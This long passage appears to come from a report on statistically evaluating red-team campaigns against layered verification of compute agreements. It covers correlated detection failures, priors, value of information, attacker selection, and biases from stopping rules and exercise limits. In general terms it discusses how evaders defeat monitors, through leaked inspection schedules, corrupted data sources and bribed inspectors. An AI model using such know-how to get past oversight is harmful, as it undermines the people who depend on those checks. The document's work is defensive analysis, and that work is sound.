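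Organisers who care about weak dependence could compare rates of 1% and 2% directly, but if the layers are independent, they would need about 530 trials on average to get strong evidence against 2%, even with the full record. With a campaign of feasible size, they can find out whether the layers are strongly dependent, but they will usually learn little about weak dependence.

### How the prior sets the cost

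A Bayes factor of 10 persuades only some people. The table shows about how many trials an analyst would need, on average, to become 95% confident that the layers are independent, assuming that they are and that the only alternative is the dependent case.

| Starting confidence in independence | Bayes factor needed | Trials on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 15 |
| 50% | 19 | 58 |
| 10% | 171 | 101 |

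Persuading someone who is 90% sure the layers are dependent that they are independent takes nearly seven times as many trials as reassuring someone who is already 90% sure they are independent. The ratio is this small because the evidence grows exponentially with the number of trials.

The estimate changes more slowly with an alpha-factor prior. The generic prior for two components that Ma and colleagues constructed has a weight of about 23 events and a mean of 2.05%. Halving that mean takes 23 miss events without a joint miss. If two independent layers each miss 10% of violations, 19% of trials are miss events, so halving the mean would take about 120 trials. Reducing it to a tenth of its original value would take 206 miss events (nine times the prior weight), which would require more than 1,000 trials.

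Larger stacks need more trials because their heavier priors outweigh the higher frequency of miss events. With three independent layers that each miss 10% of violations, 27% of trials are miss events, and halving the mean for a total failure takes 59 miss events, or about 220 trials. With four such layers, it takes 93 miss events, or about 270 trials.

The number of trials needed also depends on the layers' miss rates. The next table assumes two independent layers with equal miss rates and the same generic prior.

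| Miss rate of each layer | Trials needed for 23 miss events | Chance that none of the 23 is a joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,160 | 89% |
| 10% | about 120 | 29% |
| 50% | about 31 | 0.01% |

Weak layers produce miss events quickly, but a good share of these will be joint misses by chance alone. If each layer misses 10% of the time, a long campaign would raise the estimate towards 5.3% even if the layers were independent.

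Troffaes and colleagues ask how many events would make an expert halve an estimate. In this example, an answer of ten calls for about 53 trials, and an answer of 100 calls for about 530. The parties could do this calculation before they argue about whose prior is reasonable, because a party that wants a heavier prior is also asking for more trials.

### Attempts by the same team

In most campaigns, a few teams would each make many attempts. Even if every attempt uses a different route, a team's attempts share its tools, habits and gaps in knowledge. One team may know a lot about chip firmware and often beat both layers, while another never does.

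The earlier correction for repeated attempts on one route works here too, with each team treated as a cluster. If six teams make ten attempts each, and results within a team have a correlation of 0.3, the 60 attempts are worth only about 16 independent trials:

60 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 16

That value of 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation for evasion trials. With a correlation of 0.1, the same campaign would be equivalent to about 32 independent trials, and with 0.5, about 11.

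Adding teams helps much more than adding attempts. The table keeps the correlation at 0.3.

| Teams | Attempts by each | Total attempts | Worth in independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 16 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 18 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 27 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 32 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

Six teams can never be worth more than 20 independent trials, however long they work, because the equivalent number of independent trials cannot exceed the number of teams divided by the correlation. Matching 299 independent trials would take at least 90 teams. That many teams with the skills to attack on-chip security and network taps together may not exist, and each new team takes time to recruit, clear and train.

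The correction is only a rough guide when a campaign has no joint misses, because it is meant for the uncertainty of averages. If the 60 attempts were independent, a record without joint misses would put the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate at 4.9%. Treating them as 16 independent trials raises the limit to 17%. A more exact calculation gives each team its own joint miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution that produces the same correlation. It puts the limit at about 11%, equivalent to about 25 independent trials. With either adjustment, the organisers could not claim to have shown that the joint miss rate is below 5%.

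Pooling all 60 attempts also hides variation between teams. A Verifier would want to know if one team produced all the joint misses, because a state planning a real violation would try to hire people like that team.

### Whether a campaign is worth its price

A Verifier may care less about the joint miss rate than about what to do next. Value-of-information analysis estimates, before a campaign starts, how much its results are likely to improve a decision. Health economists use it to decide whether further research is worth funding. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) introduces the method, and *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) covers the calculations.

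Engineers also use the value of information, which *The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) defines as the expected reduction in the cost of a decision. The analyst first finds the action with the lowest expected cost on present knowledge, then updates the probabilities for each possible measurement result and finds the best action again. The value is the original expected cost minus the average of the new expected costs, weighted by the probability of each result. Subtracting the cost of the measurement gives the net value. In the paper's test cases, the choice is between doing nothing and making a repair that removes all risk of failure. A choice about verification can have the same form.

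In this invented example, a Verifier relies on the two layers from the running example and considers the independent and dependent cases equally likely. It estimates a 10% chance that the Prover will attempt a violation, and $10 billion in harm if a violation goes undetected. The expected harm is $10 million if the layers are independent and $50 million if they are dependent. The Verifier could spend $25 million on additional inspections that would catch everything the layers miss.

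Without a campaign, the Verifier pays $25 million for the inspections, because skipping them has an expected cost of $30 million. If it knew for certain which case was true, it would skip them in the independent case and save $15 million. That case has a probability of one half, so certainty is worth $7.5 million. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this the expected value of perfect information, and no campaign can be worth more.

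Real trials leave some doubt about whether the layers are dependent. The Verifier would skip the inspections only if the probability of dependence fell below 37.5%, the point at which buying and skipping them cost the same. Starting from even odds and counting only joint misses, the Verifier would need 13 trials with none to get below that. A campaign of 12 or fewer trials has no value for this decision, because the Verifier would buy the inspections whatever the results.

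With 20 trials, the Verifier would skip the inspections if there was no joint miss. This happens 81.8% of the time if the layers are independent, and saves $15 million. It happens 35.8% of the time if they are dependent, and then costs the Verifier an extra $25 million. In millions of dollars, the value of the campaign is

0.5 × 0.818 × 15 − 0.5 × 0.358 × 25 ≈ 1.65

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, at a price of $30,000 a trial. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

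| Trials | Skip the inspections if joint misses are | Value of information | Cost of trials | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (never) | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.65 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0 | 3.58 | 1.50 | 2.08 |
| 75 | 0 or 1 | 4.88 | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 2 or fewer | 5.43 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| 200 | 4 or fewer | 6.78 | 6.00 | 0.78 |

The best campaign has about 75 trials, but any number between 60 and 110 is nearly as good. The 299 trials needed to show a joint miss rate below 1% would cost about $9 million, more than certainty would be worth. Recording all four outcomes instead of only the joint misses would raise the value of 75 trials from $4.9 million to about $6 million at little extra cost, since the red team has to run the same trials anyway.

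Clustering can eliminate the gain. If each team made ten attempts, and attempts by the same team had a correlation of 0.3, the 75 attempts would provide only as much information as about 20 independent ones. The campaign would then cost $2.25 million and produce information worth about $1.65 million.

The value of certainty also depends on the prior. Certainty would be worth $1.5 million to a Verifier who was already 90% sure that the layers were dependent, and $2.5 million to one who was 90% sure that they were independent. It would be worth most, about $9.4 million, to a Verifier whose probability of dependence was at the 37.5% threshold.

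All these values are averages over results that nobody has seen yet. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) notes that the actual value of data depends on the unknown quantity itself, so a buyer has to compare the expected value with the price. A sound purchase can still turn out badly. If the layers are dependent, 75 trials will produce at most one joint miss about 11% of the time, and the Verifier will wrongly skip the inspections.

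#### Using the estimate in the decision

Even after running the trials, the Verifier could make the wrong decision by using the upper confidence limit as its estimate of the joint miss rate. After 75 trials without a joint miss, the upper 95% limit is 3.9%. A cautious Verifier who used that figure would expect $39 million of harm and buy the inspections for $25 million. But on the example's prior, the probability of dependence has fallen to about 4%, and the expected harm is less than $12 million, which is under half the price of the inspections.

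Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of caution backfired. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The upper 95% limit on the false positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the mean of a distribution based on expert advice gave her a 5.3% chance. Overstating the false positive rate had made a real illness look less likely. A Verifier would make the same mistake if it dismissed an alarm based on the upper limit of a layer's false alarm rate, as measured during periods of honest work.

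When a campaign serves no single decision and several parties only want a better estimate, squared error is the natural loss. *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (2023) covers this case for categorical data such as outcome patterns, and proves that the expected value of sample information is never negative. For an alpha factor with a beta prior of weight s, N miss events reduce the expected variance to s/(N + s) of the prior variance. With the generic nuclear prior, 23 miss events halve the variance on average, and this figure does not assume that none of them are joint.

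With more layers and more possible actions, there are too many possible results to list, so analysts have to simulate them. Friedli and colleagues point out that ordinary simulation is inefficient when the results that would change the decision are rare. They compare ways to simulate fewer results, including one that draws more of them from the region where the decision would change.

The costs will probably be the hardest inputs to agree on. If the harm were $100 billion, the Verifier in the example would buy the inspections whether or not the layers were independent, and if it were $1 billion, the Verifier would never buy them. The campaign could not change the decision at either figure. Independence affects the decision only if the harm is between $5 billion and $25 billion, so two parties with the same prior but different estimates of the harm could disagree about whether to hold the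 campaign at all.

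## How the choice of attacks and attackers biases the estimate

The calculations so far used the same chance of a joint miss for every trial. In a real campaign, that chance depends on who is attacking and which attack, meaning which way of hiding a violation, they try. Either choice can bias the estimate up or down, and running more trials of the same kind does not correct the bias.

### What the campaign should estimate

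The organisers might want to estimate the average joint miss rate over a list of attacks, which describes how well the layers detect violations in general. They might instead want the success rate of an adversary who looks for the best attack and uses only that one, as a state planning a serious violation presumably would.

A single campaign can overestimate the average joint miss rate and underestimate the rate for the best attack. Suppose there are 20 ways to attack two layers. Both layers miss each of 18 attacks 0.5% of the time, another attack 20% of the time and the last 40% of the time, for an average of about 3.5%. The red team notices the 20% attack, uses half its trials on it and spreads the rest over the 18 ordinary ones. It never thinks of the 40% attack. Its joint miss rate will be about 10%, which is three times the average and a quarter of the rate for the best attack.

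The choice of quantity also affects what counts as an improvement. If three attacks have joint miss rates of 12%, 8% and 1%, completely blocking the 12% attack cuts the average from 7% to 3%. But an adversary who switches to the next best attack still succeeds 8% of the time.

### How differences in difficulty create joint misses

Some attacks are harder to detect than others and, as an earlier example showed, this alone can make layers miss the same attacks. The general result comes from research on software for aircraft and other critical systems. Engineers hoped to make such software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when these versions would fail independently.

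Their central quantity is θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. For verification, θ(x) can stand for the probability that a layer misses attack x. It can lie anywhere between zero and one because the outcome depends partly on luck, such as which chips an inspector samples. If θ(x) is the same for two layers, and they miss any given attack independently of each other, then both miss attack x with probability θ(x)².

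The joint miss rate for a whole campaign is the average of θ(x)² over the mixture of attacks in it, written E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(joint) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here (E[θ])² is the chance overlap, and Var(θ) measures how much the attacks differ in difficulty. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically all attacks are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this was unlikely in most applications.

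For example, suppose each layer misses half the attacks 2% of the time and the other half 18% of the time. Its average miss rate is 10%, as in the running example, but the joint miss rate is

(0.02² + 0.18²) / 2 = 1.64%

instead of 1%. No shared supplier, inspector or data source links these layers. But when layer A misses an attack, the attack was probably a hard one. The probability of that rises from 50% to 90%, and layer B's chance of missing the same attack rises from 10% to 16.4%.

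The error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. Three such layers jointly miss 0.29% of attacks, almost three times the 0.1% expected under independence, and six jointly miss 17 in a million instead of one. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a vote among five program versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, but would have reduced them more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions had failed independently.

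The dependence estimated from a campaign therefore varies with its mix of attacks. The table shows the same two kinds of attack in different proportions.

| Share of hard attacks | Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.36% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.64% | 1.00% |
| 90% | 16.4% | 2.92% | 2.69% |
| 100% | 18% | 3.24% | 3.24% |

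A red team that tries only hard attacks measures a joint miss rate of 3.24%, twice the rate for an even mixture. It finds no dependence within its sample, because each layer misses 18% of these attacks and 18% of 18% is 3.24%. An analyst might then assume the layers are independent, multiply the 10% miss rates from ordinary tests of each layer, and get a joint miss rate of 1%, which is too low. But 3.24% is the right figure for an adversary who can recognise the hard attacks and avoid the others.

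### Layers with different weak points

Layers as different as power sensors and a whistleblower programme may not have trouble with the same attacks. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that teams deliberately develop by different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each layer now has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and

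P(joint) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for one layer to detect tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose layer A misses half the attacks 2% of the time and the rest 18% of the time, and layer B does the reverse. Each layer misses 10% on average, but the joint miss rate is 2% of 18%, or 0.36%, about a third of the 1% expected if the layers were independent.

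Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed both models in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. One set of experimental data showed it, but they considered that case rather contrived. They did think it reasonable to expect different methods to have somewhat different weak points, which would make Eckhardt and Lee's model the pessimistic extreme.

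Different weak points do not make up for a layer's high overall miss rate. Suppose layer B misses 60% of the attacks that A nearly always catches, and 20% of those that are hard for A. The covariance is negative, but A and B together miss 2.4% of attacks, compared with 1.64% if A were paired with another layer just like it.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended these models beyond software to other kinds of systems. According to the 2001 review, using sensors based on different physical principles is a good way to reduce the correlation between sensor failures, but it doesn't ensure that the designers' mistakes in processing the readings will be independent. In verification, a power monitor and a network tap measure different things, but the people who set their alarm thresholds might overlook the same disguise.

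### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is the software experiment that Littlewood and Povyakalo used to quantify doubt. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

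Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a common set could have filtered out the faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate across all the programs was 0.07%. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if they failed independently. Their figures imply about 126 times in a million tests. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Two of the inputs each caused eight programs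 to fail.

The number of shared failures varied widely between pairs of programs, which the total doesn't show. Program 8 failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from the other university, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at the same rates, they would probably never have failed on the same input. But program 22, the least reliable, failed 9,656 times and shared only 15 of those failures with program 6, close to the 11 expected by chance.

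Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem were hardest, which is what one would expect if difficulty varies as Eckhardt and Lee describe.

Diversity still helped a great deal. Groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have averaged about one failure in a million.

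#### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that it had tested a casual programming process rather than the method itself, because the program was small, the programmers were students doing a class project, and 200 acceptance tests were too few for critical software. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs. The programmers in that study removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

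Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The six-program study had counted faults rather than joint failures and had not tested independence. Counting identical faults also misses cases where quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and had also rejected independence.

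The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether the programs failed independently. The critics had a better case on how far the result extends, but Knight and Leveson had said from the start that it might not hold for other programs. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that verification layers fail independently, but it does not show how strongly they depend on each other. Its million inputs were also drawn at random from a realistic mixture, so it measured an average, and nobody searched for the inputs that would defeat the most programs.

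### Antivirus products as a closer parallel

Antivirus software has opponents who want to avoid detection, so it resembles verification more closely. In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues studied 1,599 malware samples that a network of decoy computers had collected over 178 days. Detection engines from 32 antivirus products scanned the samples. The first analysis of these data suggested that using more than one product would significantly improve detection. The same researchers note in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that such empirical evidence is rare.

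The design is a good model for an evasion campaign. Because the products examined the same samples, each sample gives a joint result for all 496 pairs of products.

However, the samples were whatever reached the decoys, so the measured benefit is an average over the attacks then in circulation. An attacker with copies of two products could keep altering a program until both missed it. The joint miss rate on the decoys' samples does not measure how often that would work.

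### Repeated search

An adversary who can try many times may succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to. Twenty independent tries at a route with a 1% joint miss rate succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

After 69 tries the chance is about even.

If the layers are already in operation, every failed try is a detection. They will almost certainly catch the adversary on its first try, so its chance of getting through unnoticed is still only 1%. The 18% matters if the adversary can practise in private, for example on chips it owns or on copies of the sensors.

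Practice also helps only if a success is repeatable. If the 1% joint miss rate comes from luck, such as which chips the inspectors sample, a successful rehearsal does not make the real attack more likely to succeed. But the same 1% average could also arise if one variant of the attack in every 100 exploits a permanent flaw and always works, while the other 99 never do. A team that rehearses 20 variants would then have about an 18% chance of finding one that works, and could use it with confidence.

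Software faults differ in a similar way. Ammann and Knight tried slightly altered versions of inputs on which programs from the 1986 experiment had failed. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. After each joint miss, a red team could try slightly altered versions of the attack to learn whether it had found a wide gap or had been lucky. Under the earlier counting rule, these repeats would still count as one trial.

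The organisers should record both the trials and how many variants the team rehearsed. A joint miss after 500 rehearsals is less worrying than one on the first attempt, although a state with several years to prepare could rehearse that many times. Few red teams will have that much time, so a campaign will usually understate what such a state could achieve.

Searching the results for the most successful route can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose a team tries 20 routes ten times each, and every route has a true joint miss rate of 5%. There is an 83% chance that at least one route will produce two or more joint misses and appear to have a rate of 20% or higher. To avoid this, the organisers should run new trials on the best route and estimate its rate only from those.

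### Who does the attacking

Differences in attackers' skill have the same effect as differences in attacks' difficulty. Suppose half the teams are novices and half are experts, and each layer misses 2% of the novices' attempts and 18% of the experts'. Pooling the results gives a joint miss rate of 1.64% and makes the layers look dependent, though they miss independently within each group. A Verifier who expects a rival state to employ experts should use the experts' joint miss rate of 3.24%, however many novices took part.

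Inside knowledge can weaken several layers at once. Suppose a leaked inspection schedule raises the miss rate of each of two layers from 10% to 40%. If the layers otherwise miss independently, the joint miss rate rises from 1% to 16%. A campaign will measure 16% if the red team has the schedule and 1% if it doesn't, and each figure is correct for attackers with the same knowledge. In Field Test 34, the evaders had a strong inside position because the staff who falsified the samples also ran the laboratories.

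The people who built the layers know them best, but if recruited as attackers, they may again overlook weaknesses they missed during design. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that the people who devise tests tend to make the same errors as the programmers. Builders may also be reluctant to expose flaws in their own product.

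A subtler bias arises if each team knows only one layer. Suppose layer A misses 40% of attacks by a team of its own builders and layer B misses 5% of them, with the figures reversed for a team of B's builders. If the layers miss independently against each team, the joint miss rate is 2% for both teams. Each layer misses 22.5% of the pooled attacks, so independent layers would jointly miss 5.1%. The layers therefore seem to compensate for each other's weaknesses, but a state that hired builders of both could achieve a joint miss rate of 16%.

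### Whether an intelligent adversary has a success probability

One can object that an intelligent adversary has no fixed probability of success. Unlike a failing pump, a state can study the layers before it picks an attack, and can change its plans when it learns the results of a red-team campaign. On this view, a joint miss rate of 5% measures the red team's success and is weak evidence of how often the state would succeed.

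A campaign can estimate how often a stated class of attacker succeeds, even though the objection holds for adversaries in general. The class might be teams of six engineers who have experience with chip firmware, six months to prepare, copies of every device and no insider. These teams also think and adapt, and the trial results reflect that. Software engineers face a similar limit. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that testers cannot use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

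An estimate for one class of attackers is also a minimum for stronger attackers, but it gives no maximum. A state with more time, money and knowledge than the six engineers can do everything they can, so its best attack should succeed at least as often as theirs, provided the layers have not changed.

Publishing the results would harm an estimate of the average more than an estimate for the best attack. Once adversaries know which attacks work, they will stop using the others, and the average over the old list will no longer describe their behaviour. The rate for the best attack already assumes an adversary who chooses well. No campaign can determine which class a particular state belongs to. Intelligence analysts have to judge that, and they may disagree.

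### Sampling plans that reduce the bias

The organisers should write down the class of attacker and the quantity they want to estimate before they recruit anyone. If they want both the average success rate across attacks and the success rate of the best attack, they need two kinds of trial. In assigned trials, they draw an attack at random from a list and tell the team to carry it out. In free-choice trials, the team gets a fixed budget and looks for the best attack it can find. The organisers should analyse the two sets of results separately, because a pooled figure would measure neither quantity.

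For the assigned trials, the organisers can divide the attacks into classes and sample each class separately, as software testers do with different kinds of input. The four tasks of a verification layer that Baker and colleagues list suggest four classes:

- misdescribing declared work;
- declaring work truthfully that breaks the rules;
- running extra work on declared clusters;
- using undeclared clusters.

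If class i makes up a share wᵢ of the target mixture and has a joint miss rate pᵢ, the overall joint miss rate is the sum of wᵢpᵢ. The number of trials in each class does not have to match its share, so the organisers can run more trials of hard attacks without biasing the result.

In the earlier example with equal shares of easy and hard attacks, suppose the campaign has 100 trials and uses 90 of them for hard attacks. The raw joint miss rate would be about 2.9%, but weighting the joint miss rates for easy and hard attacks equally brings the estimate back to 1.64%. The standard error is 0.99 percentage points, compared with 1.26 for an even split. An even split would need about 160 trials to match that precision. Using fewer trials this way depends on knowing beforehand which attacks are hard.

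The weights on attack classes are harder to justify than the sampling, because nobody knows how often real violators would use each class. Publishing the rate for each class would let readers apply their own weights. It would also show whether the dependence persists within a class or comes from mixing easy attacks with hard ones.

Each team should attempt every class of attack, in random order. If experts got all the hard attacks and novices the easy ones, nobody could separate the effects of skill and difficulty. A team that targets two layers should include people who know each layer. Outsiders with full access to the design documents can supply some of that knowledge without sharing the builders' habits.

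Some attacks should also remain secret from the builders until the trials begin. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each software version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If builders have strengthened two layers against the same published list of attacks, a campaign that uses the list will find few joint misses, even though the layers may share the weaknesses that remain.

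No list will include every attack, but free-choice trials can help estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial will use a new route is the number of routes seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If six routes each appeared only once in 40 trials, the estimate is 15%. This assumes that the next team resembles the earlier ones and works independently of them, and it excludes any attack that the exercise rules forbid.

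## How stopping rules and exercise limits bias the estimate

The rules of an exercise can distort its results even if the organisers choose the attacks and attackers well. Some rules end a trial or a whole campaign early to save money. Others stop the red team from doing things that a real violator might do, such as bribing an inspector. These limits tend to hide the links between layers that the campaign should measure.

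### Trials that end at the first detection

One detection is enough to expose a real violation, so organisers may want to end each trial at the first alarm. Suppose layer A reports first in each of 100 trials and catches 90 violations, which ends those trials. The other ten continue, and layer B misses the violation in three of them.

Ending trials early does not bias the joint miss rate of 3%, because a violation that A caught could not have become a joint miss. But it leaves open whether the layers are dependent. B missed 30% of the violations that got past A, perhaps because the same attacks defeat both layers, or because B misses 30% of all violations. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what B would have done in the 90 trials that ended before it finished.

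| Violations B would have missed among the 90 | B's overall miss rate | Joint misses expected if independent | What the 3 observed joint misses would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.3 | Strong dependence |
| 7 | 10% | 1 | Dependence |
| 27 | 30% | 3 | Independence |
| 60 | 63% | 6.3 | The layers cover each other's weaknesses |

The record fits all four rows equally well, but the effect of replacing A differs between them. Suppose the Verifier replaces A with a new layer that also misses 10% of violations but is independent of B. The new pair would jointly miss 0.3% of violations in the first row, a tenth of the present rate, and 6.3% in the last row, more than twice the present rate.

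Recording B's unfinished trials as misses would make the estimate worse. B would then appear to miss 93% of violations. Independent layers with those miss rates would jointly miss 9.3%, so the observed joint miss rate of 3% would wrongly make the layers appear to compensate for each other.

Separate tests of B could supply the missing data if they used the same attacks and attackers. If B missed 10% of violations in those tests, missing three out of ten in the joint exercise would hint at dependence, though an independent layer would miss at least three 7% of the time.

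It is better to run each trial to its deadline, even after one layer raises an alarm, so that every layer can finish. Each layer sends its alarms to neutral controllers, who log them without telling the red team or the other layers' operators. Running to the deadline matters most for slow layers. A whistleblower may take months to come forward, so if trials ended whenever a network tap raised an alarm, they would produce almost no data on the whistleblower programme. The controllers also need to act out the usual follow-up to each alarm, because operators who see no response will guess that an exercise is under way.

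If finishing every trial is impractical, the organisers can finish a random sample of those that A ends. Drawing the sample before the campaign starts prevents anyone from choosing the interesting cases. Suppose the sample includes 30 of the 90 violations that A caught, and B misses two of them. This suggests that B would have missed about six of the 90. Adding the three joint misses puts B's overall miss rate at about 9%. Its miss rate for violations that A missed is much higher, at 30%, which suggests dependence.

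### Campaigns that stop at the first joint miss

After a red team has beaten both layers once, the organisers may see little reason to pay for more trials. If the first joint miss comes on trial n, the obvious estimate of the joint miss rate is 1/n. On average this estimate is much too high. For a true rate p, its average is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

which is about 16% when p is 5%.

Very short campaigns cause most of the error. One campaign in twenty has a joint miss on its first trial, which gives an estimate of 100%. These campaigns alone add five percentage points to the average estimate. The median estimate is only about 7%.

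Organisers who want a simple unbiased estimate can continue until the third joint miss, then divide two by one less than the number of trials. If the true rate is 5%, this takes 60 trials on average, and the estimate averages exactly 5%. Dividing three by the number of trials would give 7.2% on average.

A Bayesian analyst does not need to know the stopping rule. If the first joint miss comes on trial n, the likelihood is

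p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If the organisers had instead fixed the number of trials at n and seen one joint miss, the likelihood would be n times as large for every value of p. That factor cancels when the analyst normalises the posterior, so both campaigns give the same posterior for p.

The prior also reduces the effect of an early joint miss. With a prior mean of 5% and a weight of 20 trials, a joint miss on the first trial raises the estimate to 9.5%, not 100%. If the true rate is 5%, the estimates from campaigns that stop at the first joint miss average about 5.9%. This is a favourable case because the prior mean equals the true rate.

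The argument fails if the decision to stop depends on information missing from the record. Suppose a builder privately warns the organisers that the next planned attack would defeat both layers, and they end the campaign to avoid embarrassment. The decision is then evidence about the layers, and an analyst who sees only the completed trials will underestimate the joint miss rate.

### Results that nobody publishes

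Selective reporting misleads a Bayesian analyst as much as anyone else. Suppose a state that wants fewer inspections privately runs five campaigns of 20 trials each against a pair of layers with a true joint miss rate of 5%. There is an 89% chance that at least one campaign has no joint miss, and the state publishes only that one.

A reader with the same prior as before would lower the estimate from 5% to 2.5%. The full record would probably contain about five joint misses in 100 trials, which would leave the estimate at 5%. The reader used the probability that a given campaign has no joint miss, but should have used the probability that at least one of the state's five campaigns has none. This mistake makes the published result appear to favour a rate of 1% over a rate of 5% by a factor of 2.3, when the correct factor is 1.1.

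Selection can also bias the estimate in the other direction. A red team that wants to show off its skill, or a rival state that wants more inspections, has a reason to publish only the joint misses.

The parties can prevent both problems by registering each campaign with a neutral body before it starts. They would specify the planned number of trials, the stopping rule and the grounds for discarding a trial. The neutral body would then publish the counts for every registered campaign, including those that ended early.

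### Granted defeats

Organisers grant a defeat when they declare one layer beaten so that the red team can go straight to the next. In the earlier example, four granted defeats would replace the 40 or so trials needed to collect four real misses by layer A.

But violations that get past A in a real trial often differ from ordinary ones, and that difference is lost when the organisers grant the defeat of A. In the dependent case of the running example, a common cause defeats both layers in 4.7% of violations, and B misses half of the violations that A misses. If the organisers switch A off and send ordinary violations to B, they will find that B misses 10%. Multiplying this by A's 10% miss rate gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 5%.

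The error is larger if the red team no longer has a reason to create the common cause. Suppose that in a real attack the team would corrupt a data source to get past A, and that this would also make B miss the violation. If the team no longer has to get past A in the exercise, it doesn't corrupt the data source. B then misses only 5.6% of violations, its rate without the common cause, and the estimated joint miss rate falls to 0.56%, about a ninth of the true rate.

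A granted defeat can also make B look too weak. Beating the on-chip checks takes time, money and accomplices, any of whom might later contact the whistleblower programme. A team granted this defeat still has its whole budget for the next layer and has no accomplices from the first who could report it.

Organisers can avoid much of the bias by granting the cause of a defeat instead of the defeat itself. They might give the red team a corrupted data source or a copy of the inspection schedule, and leave both layers running. The campaign then measures how often both layers miss with and without the cause, and the overall rate is

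P(joint) = c × P(joint with the cause) + (1 − c) × P(joint without it)

Here c is the probability that a real violator would manage to create the cause. In the running example, the layers jointly miss every violation when the cause is present and 0.31% of violations when it is absent. The overall joint miss rate is 1.3% if c is 1%, 5% if c is 4.7%, and 10.3% if c is 10%. The parties cannot estimate c from the trials and have to judge it from other evidence, but they can calculate how much the overall rate depends on it.

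Organisers can also start from attacks that beat A in earlier tests of A alone and try them on both layers together. This keeps whatever made those attacks succeed, but organisers need a stock of such attacks first. In either design, a granted defeat should never count as a miss by A, because A was not tested.

### Attacks that the rules forbid

Most exercises will forbid some attacks because bribing a real inspector is a crime, tampering with a real supply chain could leave faults in chips that other customers use, and few states would let a red team handle real secrets. But a corrupt inspector or a compromised supplier is also a likely common cause of joint misses.

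A ban on such attacks therefore distorts the joint miss rate much more than the miss rates of single layers. If the rules exclude the common cause in the running example, each layer's measured miss rate falls by a little less than half, from 10% to 5.6%. The measured joint miss rate falls from 5% to 0.31%, a sixteenth of its true value. The layers also look independent, since 5.6% of 5.6% is 0.31%. More trials under the same rules would make the organisers more confident in these estimates without correcting the bias.

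Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that current AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks the larger systems around them. They also cite research finding that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks. A team with those habits might leave out inspectors and suppliers even if the rules allowed it to attack them.

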